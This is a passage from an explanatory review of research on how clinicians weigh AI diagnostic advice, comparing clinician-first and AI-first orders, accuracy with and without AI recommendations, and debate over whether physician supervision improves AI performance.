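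Asking people to reflect on the advice doesn't seem to help. In the second experiment, some students rated how strongly the advice had influenced them. The most common rating was 10 out of 10, but the students who gave ratings were still about as confident in the advice as advice-first students who hadn't. The illusion is small, though, compared with the students' general overconfidence. The range contained the right year for only 15 of the 100 events.

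Koehler and Beauregard compared people's estimates with the advisor's, not with the true values, so their results don't show which order leads to more accurate estimates. They suggest that the influence of early advice might even improve accuracy, by offsetting people's tendency to give advice too little weight.

Rader and colleagues compared the accuracy of people who guessed ages from photographs and saw a suggested age either before or after making their own guess. In an online experiment with 1,232 people, some suggestions were reasonable and others were extreme, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who guessed first were more accurate. Those who saw the advice first tended to anchor on it, even when it was improbably high or low.

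More surprisingly, they also did worse when the advice was good. In another experiment, with 605 people, the advice was always the median guess of a separate group. People who saw it before the photograph trusted it less than people who had already guessed, and they used it as a starting point, adjusting a little higher or lower. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect, and found that people who saw advice first were more likely to judge it unfavorably and look for other cues.

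Seeing advice first raised people's confidence in it in one set of experiments and lowered it in the other. The kind of advice may explain the difference. A median age is close to what most people would guess, so people who guess first often find that the advice agrees with them, which makes them trust it. Students' guesses at the start of the Ming dynasty may differ widely, so people who guess first mostly find that the advice disagrees with them. An AI that is usually right about things clinicians can also see would be more like the median age, and clinicians who looked first would often find real agreement with it.

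Guessing first had a drawback in the age experiments too. People followed the advice when it was close to their own guess and tended to ignore it when it was far away. Ignoring distant advice protects people when the advice is badly wrong, such as when they are told that a 40-year-old is 60. But in the example of the 100 cancers, the AI could help the radiologist only in cases where they disagreed.

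Bad advice can also sway people who have already formed an opinion. *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017) describes four experiments in which judges moved their estimates towards advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. The researchers attribute this to anchoring. Politeness might explain some of it, since Harvey and Fischer, as Treffenstädt recounts, suspected that judges make token concessions so that advisors will go on helping them. But the effect persisted after the researchers had controlled for deliberate use of the advice.

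AI advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. With money at stake, the rate with advice rose only to 7%. The experiment compared advice with no advice, so it doesn't show what delaying the advice would do. In a hospital, "I don't know" can be a useful answer because it may lead to another test or a colleague's opinion. A form that clinicians fill in before seeing the AI's answer could record this response, if it offers "I don't know" as an option.

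For single pieces of advice, the best laboratory evidence favors forming an opinion first. In Rader and colleagues' experiments, even people who saw the advice first did better than people who got none, so the evidence doesn't support withholding advice altogether.

### Why people favor their own opinion

Researchers have proposed several causes of egocentric discounting, and how a hospital could reduce it depends on which is right.

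Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people discount advice mainly because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. A judge knows why she thinks a bowl of rice has 200 calories, but she sees only the advisor's number. This fits their second study, in which knowing the food was enough to give people reasons of their own. It also fits the third, in which people who saw the advice before they had any such reasons weighted the different estimates more equally. If this explanation is right, clinicians can be expected to discount an AI less when it gives reasons for its recommendation. The GPs' background reading on their cancer risk calculator made no clear difference, but it described the calculator in general and didn't explain its estimate for the particular patient.

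Commitment is another possible explanation, since people may stick to an answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that this explains their results, because their students answered neutral questions alone at a computer, earned money for accuracy, and freely changed their answers in the third study. Commitment probably matters more in a hospital, however.

A radiologist's first reading may go on record under her name, and colleagues or a court may later see that she changed it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel expect commitment to an initial opinion to have a strong effect when the opinion is public or when changing it threatens a person's self-image. If so, keeping first readings private, or at least making revisions routine, would help.

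A third possibility is that the judge's own estimate acts as an anchor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel object that their second and third studies never asked the judges who knew the food for a first estimate, so there was no explicit anchor. This objection isn't very strong, because they also assume that those judges had formed estimates in their heads, which could presumably anchor them too. Better evidence against anchoring as the main cause comes from the studies Treffenstädt cites, which compared the explanations directly.

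People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than others. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reply that this can't by itself explain why people give more weight to better advice, and less weight to any advice when they know more about the subject. That seems right, but someone who overrates her own judgment can still adjust to the quality of the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting to confidence in one's first decision combined with little trust in the advice, which would fit either explanation. Treffenstädt cites work by Lim and O'Connor in which people discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own even when they could see the outcomes, though such feedback ought to correct an inflated view of one's own judgment.

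These four causes can operate together. Pálfi and colleagues make this point about anchoring and unequal access to reasons, and all four could easily affect a radiologist who is reluctant to change a reading.

### From calorie counts to scans

The blindfold effect depends on having several advisors, because their errors partly cancel out when a blindfolded judge settles somewhere in the middle. With only one advisor, a blindfolded judge could do little but copy the advice. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first study, a single estimate was off by an average of 91.2 calories, and the average of two estimates was off by 74.1. Copying one advisor would therefore give an error of about 91 calories, while a judge who knew the food and averaged the advice with her own estimate would be off by about 74. For a clinician with a single AI, a blindfold would mean doing what the AI recommends.

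Favoring one's own opinion also reduces accuracy less when there is only one advisor. If all the estimates are equally good, judges should give their own half the weight with one advisor and a sixth with five. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people gave their own estimate about 60% of the weight, which is close to right with one advisor but far too much with five. The problem becomes serious again if the one advisor is an AI that is much more accurate than the clinician.

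People may not always cling so tightly to their own view. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, all participants made a forecast before seeing any advice, and they still made considerable use of the advice. When they saw forecasts from two AIs, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 to the AIs', close to a third each. When they had only one advisor, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the first AI, 0.55 to the second and 0.55 to a human expert, so human advice can get this much weight too. (These are least-squares weights. Averaging each participant's ratios instead gives 0.41 for the second AI and 0.44 for the expert.)

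Many experiments with AI advisors can't show whether committing to an answer before seeing advice matters, because they use the judge-advisor sequence, in which every participant answers first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, every participant makes a yes-or-no prediction and rates their confidence before any AI's advice appears.

Another difference is how much the judge's own look at the case adds to the advice. The calorie students knew no more than their advisors, who were much like them and had seen the names of the foods. The advice already reflected more or less everything the students knew, which would explain why learning the name added nothing. A radiologist has years of training and may see something on the scan that the AI missed. Rader and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide to radiology, because guessing an age from a photograph is at least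 a visual task and it came with one suggestion at a time.

These experiments are still an imperfect guide to clinical practice, because the participants weren't experts and the bad advice was deliberately extreme. A blood vessel that an AI has marked as a nodule is a more plausible mistake than a 40-year-old marked as 60, and a radiologist may accept it even if she has looked at the scan first. The risk is especially high if she made the same mistake herself. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), on AI-assisted pathology, looks for confirmation bias when the expert and the AI err in the same direction.

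Clinicians also often have information that the AI lacks. *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) recommends that they "divide and conquer", leaving the model to process the information it has and concentrating on the rest. Suppose an AI gives a lung nodule a 12% chance of being cancer, based on a single scan. The radiologist knows from old scans at another hospital that the nodule hasn't grown in five years. If she estimates 3% from all the evidence and then averages that with the AI's 12%, she gets 7.5%, which gives too little weight to the old scans. She would do better to start from 12% and ask how far the old scans should lower it.

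That is a reason to show her the AI's figure early, at least when the AI handles its part of the problem better than she does. But if the AI has misread the scan, she starts from a wrong figure, and she won't notice unless she reads the scan herself.

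## Clinicians with and without the recommendation

The simplest reason to hide a recommendation would be that clinicians are more accurate without it. Experiments with students can't show whether that is true, but several studies have had clinicians diagnose cases both with and without an AI. A reasonably good AI usually improves their accuracy by a few percentage points, or not at all. This average effect combines a gain when the AI is right with a loss when it is wrong, and the loss per case can be much larger than the gain.

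### A standard model and a biased one

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and then six with an AI's predictions.

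Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

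Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. Some highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of old age, not pneumonia. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them, and that difference could easily be due to chance. According to HealthDay, Jabbour and colleagues concluded that "clinicians may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

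### The break-even point

These figures allow a rough estimate of when showing the AI's predictions stops being worthwhile. Let $b$ be the share of cases in which the prediction comes from a biased model. Without heatmaps, the average change in accuracy from showing the predictions is

$$2.9\,(1-b) - 11.3\,b = 2.9 - 14.2\,b$$

This is zero when $b$ is 2.9/14.2, or 0.20. If fewer than about one case in five comes from the biased model, clinicians do better on average with the predictions than without them. In the trial, half the cases came from the biased model, so clinicians who saw predictions without heatmaps lost about 4.2 points on average.

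The estimate is imprecise. The break-even share would be 3% if the true gain were at the bottom of its confidence interval and the true loss were at its largest, and 42% with the largest gain and the smallest loss. For predictions with heatmaps, the break-even share is 4.4/13.5, or about one case in three.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Clinicians respond to each model in the same way whatever the mix. If biased predictions were rare, clinicians might trust the AI more and lose more each time it misled them.
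- Without the AI, clinicians would do as well as they did on their first two cases. Everyone did those cases first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the later changes.
- All errors matter equally. In a hospital, some missed diagnoses do far more harm than others.
- Real biased models are about as misleading as these ones.

One case in five is also not an error rate, because a model that predicts pneumonia in every 80-year-old will be right about some of them, and the standard model was sometimes wrong. A hospital therefore can't just compare its own AI's error rate with the 20%. It would need to know how often its AI makes systematic errors like those of the biased models.

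### Following right and wrong advice

*Do as AI say* looks more closely at what happens when individual recommendations are wrong. It gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but half of the doctors believed they came from an AI called CHEST-AI.

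Radiologists did about 40% better when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors did about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but their diagnostic accuracy didn't change. Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool may therefore be a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

In both cases where the advice was wrong, about 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. The study calls the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that they are a distinct type of doctor. If every radiologist had had an even chance of catching each error, about 25% would have missed both and 25% would have caught both.

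The doctors always saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one. They also had to say whether they agreed with it and supply another diagnosis if they didn't, which probably made agreeing easier.

Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger gap in a mammography experiment, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice, so it shows that wrong advice is dangerous but not how often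 the radiologists would have been right with no advice.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) compared diagnoses made with and without advice from a real AI that made its own mistakes. 21 endoscopists watched 504 short videos of growths found during colonoscopies and decided, first without advice, whether each was an adenoma, a kind that can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, they saw the same videos again with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

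Reverberi and colleagues measured the AI's influence with odds ratios. When the AI was right, seeing its diagnosis multiplied the odds that the endoscopist was right by 3.48. When it was wrong, those odds were multiplied by 0.54. Suppose an endoscopist has a 75% chance of diagnosing a growth correctly on her own, which is odds of 3 to 1. Correct advice raises her chance to about 91%, and incorrect advice lowers it to about 62%. (The overall gain was much smaller than the first of these figures suggests, probably because the endoscopists were already right about most of the growths that the AI got right.)

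The endoscopists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but the incorrect advice still hurt their performance. They seem to have told the two apart by judging how confident the AI was. The AI didn't display a confidence score, but its diagnosis could change or disappear as the video played, and the endoscopists took this as a sign of uncertainty. When their diagnosis in the first session had differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's diagnosis 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unconfident. Its apparent confidence was a useful guide, because the AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident and 67% when it seemed very unconfident.

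Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial may have had no such warning from the biased models. A model that has learned to associate age with pneumonia can assign as much confidence to its mistakes as to its correct predictions.

The expert endoscopists were more likely than the novices to accept wrong advice. Reverberi and colleagues think the experts were being careful, since they were more willing to accept an incorrect diagnosis of adenoma, and missing an adenoma is the more serious mistake. The AI also improved the novices' accuracy more than the experts'.

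A good AI may also fail to make clinicians more accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, yet its help didn't improve their accuracy on average. The group attributed this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight, which is egocentric discounting in a clinical setting. The AI's advice tended to help when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and to do harm when the AI was uncertain.

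### Clinicians with language models

The AIs in most of these studies gave a label or a probability. Clinicians now also consult large language models, which can discuss a whole case and give reasons.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, half of whom could use a language model alongside their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, not a significant difference. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% on its own, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Either the physicians rejected many of its good answers, or they didn't get those answers out of it.

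Pooling the trials doesn't yet show whether language models make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified, but only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. In those two, clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74.

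In two other studies, which scored diagnosis and treatment decisions together, the language model raised scores by 4.9 points (0.65 to 9.12). In a new setting, Wang and colleagues would expect anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They also found that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but that 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors.

The wider literature looks more favorable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, and most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI. But they usually measured performance on a single task over a short period and seldom measured what happened to patients.

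### The pair and the AI alone

Comparing clinicians with and without AI doesn't show how well the AI does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring.

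People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the tasks differed but the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same. The table adds the colonoscopy study and the GPT-4 trial.

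| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Classifying growths in the colon | 76.8% | 80.2% | 84.9% or 72.9% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The AI in the colonoscopy study has two accuracy figures because its output was sometimes unclear. It was right 84.9% of the time when the endoscopists could tell what it was predicting, and 72.9% of the time if unclear outputs count as errors. Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists working with the AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone, but this holds only if unclear outputs count as errors.

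Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain why bird-watchers gained from an AI that was less accurate than they were, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overrode the AI when it was right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI by itself. The studies also varied so much that neither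 average is a good forecast for a particular hospital.

These results don't support hiding the AI's recommendation from a clinician who still makes the decision, though they are sometimes taken as a reason to keep clinicians and AI apart. Hiding the recommendation moves the clinician from the table's "people with AI" column to its "people alone" column, which is lower in every row. On the fake reviews, people who could override the AI scored 4 points lower than the AI alone, while people working without it scored 18 points lower than the AI.

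### Does supervision make things worse?

The August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians, whether or not they use AI, at many tasks that don't involve physical procedures. If so, it argues, keeping a physician in the loop to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

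Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, the chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company; and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. Two of the four could therefore profit if regulators allowed AI to treat patients without a physician, so there is reason to check their evidence carefully.

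OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Newer models have replaced o3 and GPT-4, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. But the comparisons aren't always fair to physicians. In one study the essay cites, physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

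The essay claims that supervision makes things worse, relying partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, which supports the claim on average when the AI is the better performer. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found, according to Medical Economics, that physicians working with AI didn't outperform AI alone. That is weaker support, because physicians who only match the AI haven't made the results worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly found no significant difference between physicians who had an AI's help and the AI alone, but its confidence interval was wide enough to allow for a large difference in either direction.

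The essay attributes the problem partly to algorithm aversion, the distrust of algorithms' advice even when it is more accurate, and partly to physicians losing their skills as they come to rely on AI. Aversion is consistent with the 227 radiologists giving the AI too little weight, but not with two other findings. Palliative care staff gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, and the radiologists in *Do as AI say* disliked the AI's advice but were swayed by it as much as by a colleague's. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

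The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The American College of Physicians also wants AI limited to a supporting role. Their argument is mostly about what physicians are for. A patient may want a person to explain the options and take responsibility, even if that person occasionally overrides a correct diagnosis. But the argument doesn't show that a physician's supervision makes the diagnosis more accurate.

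In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji instead challenges the evidence, because most of the studies measure steps in care, such as ordering the right test. He points out that decades of work on improving hospitals have shown that better steps don't always lead to healthier patients. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved the way clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. This is a good objection to replacing physicians on the strength of simulated cases, and it also applies to hospitals that show clinicians an AI's advice and assume that patients will benefit.

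### As the AI gets better

As models improve, hiding their predictions loses more correct diagnoses. With the gains and losses from Jabbour and colleagues' trial, hiding them would lose about 15 correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases if the biased model made one prediction in ten, and about 28 if it made one in a hundred. The loss would probably grow faster than this, because a better standard model should also raise clinicians' accuracy by more than the trial's 2.9 points.

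Supervision becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, and this would be true even if clinicians stayed just as good at catching errors. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and $f$ the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. The error rate with her supervision is

$$e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,f$$

This is lower than the AI's own error rate only if $f$ is less than $c\,e/(1-e)$. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer mistaken overrides she can make and still have a lower error rate than the AI.

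Take a clinician who makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases when she works alone. When she sees the AI's recommendation, she catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| AI's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors if she sees the AI's answer | Errors if the answer is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 100 |
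| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 100 |

The clinician does best without seeing the recommendation if the AI is the worst of the three. With the other two, hiding the recommendation is the worst option, but when she sees it, her overrides still add more errors than they remove. To improve on the best AI, she would have to override fewer than one in 1,000 of its correct recommendations. A fixed rule for combining her judgment with the AI's might do better than letting her choose.

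She probably wouldn't keep catching half the errors, either. A clinician who reads 50 scans a day would meet ten errors a day from an AI that is wrong one time in five, but only one every ten working days from an AI that is wrong one time in 500. With so few errors to find, she might well check less carefully.

The errors that remain may also be the hardest for people to see. In *Do as AI say*, wrong advice was especially damaging for two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things anyway. If better AIs mostly stop making the mistakes that are obvious to a radiologist, she will be less likely to notice the rest.

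The trials can't confirm this, because they used far more bad advice than a good AI would give. The suggestions were wrong a quarter of the time in *Do as AI say* and nearly a quarter of the time in the mammography experiment. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the predictions came from a biased model. Such frequent errors give clinicians some reason to stay alert. Clinicians who have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row might follow a wrong one even more readily than those in the trials did.

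## Clinician first or AI first

In experiments that compared the clinician-first and AI-first orders, clinicians ended up about equally accurate, although the order changed how closely they followed the AI.

### How the clinician-first order works

1. The clinician sees the case, such as a scan or a patient's history and test results, without the AI's output.
2. She records a judgment, and the software saves it so that she can't alter it later. The form can also ask how confident she is.
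3. The software reveals the AI's recommendation, which the AI should have produced without seeing her answer.
4. She keeps or revises her judgment, and the hospital acts on the final version.

A radiologist who must enter her own reading before she can see the AI's may enter "normal" just to get to it. She then has no real opinion of her own when the AI's answer appears. If she has studied the scan carefully, she may be reluctant to reconsider the conclusion she has just reached. Entering a reading first also takes time she could have spent on another patient.

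### Final accuracy

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the X-ray together with the AI's confidence in each finding and a red flag on every finding the AI rated at 60% or higher. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, after which they could change their answers.

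In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model and could use it from the start. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and decided whether to revise.

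*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult endocrinology cases and an AI called PULSE, which searches the medical literature before it answers. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. A separate group of three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

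| Study | AI first | Clinician first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues (findings marked correctly) | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Everett and colleagues (score on a 19-point scheme) | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues (first-listed diagnosis correct) | 45–60% (specialists), 49–62% (residents) | 48–56% (specialists) | 57% |

The veterinary figures look high because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. The share of real findings that the radiologists missed is more informative, and it was also similar, at 16% with the AI first and 17% with the clinician first.

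The 3-point difference in Everett and colleagues' trial could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. This was a secondary result in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so it needs repeating.

Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with ordinary references alone. That baseline comes from the clinician-first group's first answers, so looking at a case twice may explain part of that group's rise to 82%.

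Similar averages can also hide opposite effects. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the right answer is most certain. When the AI was right about these, AI-first radiologists were 96% accurate and clinician-first radiologists 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Seeing the AI first therefore gained 2 points in one situation and lost 4 in the other. If $e$ is the share of findings that the AI gets wrong, the net advantage of the AI-first order is

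$$2\,(1-e) - 4\,e = 2 - 6e$$

which is positive as long as the AI is wrong less than a third of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the AI-first order would come out 1.7 points ahead. The differences are small compared with their standard errors, so the exact break-even point means little. But if the pattern is real, the clinician-first order does most good with an AI that is often wrong, which a hospital shouldn't be using anyway.

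Rader and colleagues found that people guessing ages did better when they guessed before seeing advice. The clinical experiments haven't reproduced that advantage, and Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with lay people and AI had mixed results. Green and Chen found that recording a prediction first made people's predictions slightly better overall, but a later experiment found no difference. Buçinca and colleagues found that recording a prediction first made people rely less on wrong advice.

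### Agreement with the AI

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists followed the AI more when they saw its output first. They marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the clinician-first group.

Findings near the 60% cutoff give better evidence that the flag itself influenced the radiologists. A finding that the AI rates at 62% is hardly more likely to be real than one it rates at 58%, but only the first gets a flag. AI-first radiologists marked 48% of the findings just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it. Clinician-first radiologists marked 40% and 25%. Since the clinician-first radiologists almost never changed their answers after seeing the flags, their 15-point gap must mostly reflect differences between the findings. The AI-first gap was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a rough measure of the flag's effect.

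This effect appeared mostly in less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that would need immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%). The radiologists may have looked more closely at those findings regardless of what the AI indicated.

Everett and colleagues cite another experiment with physicians, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, as evidence of anchoring. It compared giving advice alongside the case, giving it after a first diagnosis, and giving none.

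Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The clinician-first specialists, who had formed an opinion first, ended up closer to the AI. Their diagnoses correlated with PULSE's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the AI-first specialists.

The difficulty of the cases may explain this. Junior specialists working alone got 35% of them right, compared with 57% for PULSE. A specialist who has struggled with a rare disease and then reads a plausible answer has good reason to adopt it. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians who had PULSE from the start used it as one more source of ideas while they were still thinking. But there were only 11 physicians, and the groups differed in experience, so the result could also reflect who was in each group.

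Even when answering first makes clinicians more independent, wrong advice can still mislead them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

Clinicians who see the AI's suggestion first do not always accept it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers of mammograms responded when the first reader was an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers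 had chosen.

### The dermatology experiments

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends the clinician-first order more firmly than its results justify. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. In another, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases.

Each participant assessed 12 images. The AI was wrong on two of them for the lay people and on an average of 2.5 for the physicians. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two orders and to one of four kinds of AI output. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

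Every participant answered twice. In the clinician-first order, they answered alone and then with the AI. In the AI-first order, they answered with the AI and then reconsidered with its output hidden.

The order made no clear difference to the accuracy of the final answers. The estimated difference among physicians was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Among lay people, the estimated difference was half a point.

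However, seeing the AI first increased the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were never right when the AI was wrong. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the groups that received language-model explanations. Among lay people the average increase was 8.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

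*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers the published version and gives the same figures for explanations as the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* repeats the finding on order and quotes Xu as saying that language-model explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians.

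The preprint calls the results on deference "clear evidence" for having the clinician commit to a diagnosis first. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a similar proposal, in which users give their own hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

Overall accuracy can be the same in both orders even if participants defer more when they see the AI first. According to the preprint's abstract, participants who saw the AI first did worse when it was wrong. If they also did slightly better when it was right, the two effects could cancel out. With 9.5 right predictions for every 2.5 wrong ones, a gain of 2.6 points when the AI was right would offset a loss of 10 points when it was wrong. A hospital might still prefer the clinician-first order if the AI's errors were unusually dangerous, but that would be a judgment about which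 errors matter most, and the experiment didn't measure harm to patients.

The evidence of deference among physicians is also weak. The eight groups averaged about 19 physicians each (153 in total), so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The main text of the preprint gives no confidence interval for this difference.

The definition of deference causes another problem, because a physician can count as deferential without ever following the AI. Working alone, the physicians named the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would have about a 74% chance of being wrong on every image that the AI got wrong, and so of counting as deferential ($0.885^{2.5} = 0.74$, if those images were no harder than the rest). This may also be why the deferential physicians had done worse on their own, and why medical students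 given the same task were more often deferential than physicians. It wouldn't by itself explain a difference between the two orders, because random assignment should put equally knowledgeable physicians in both.

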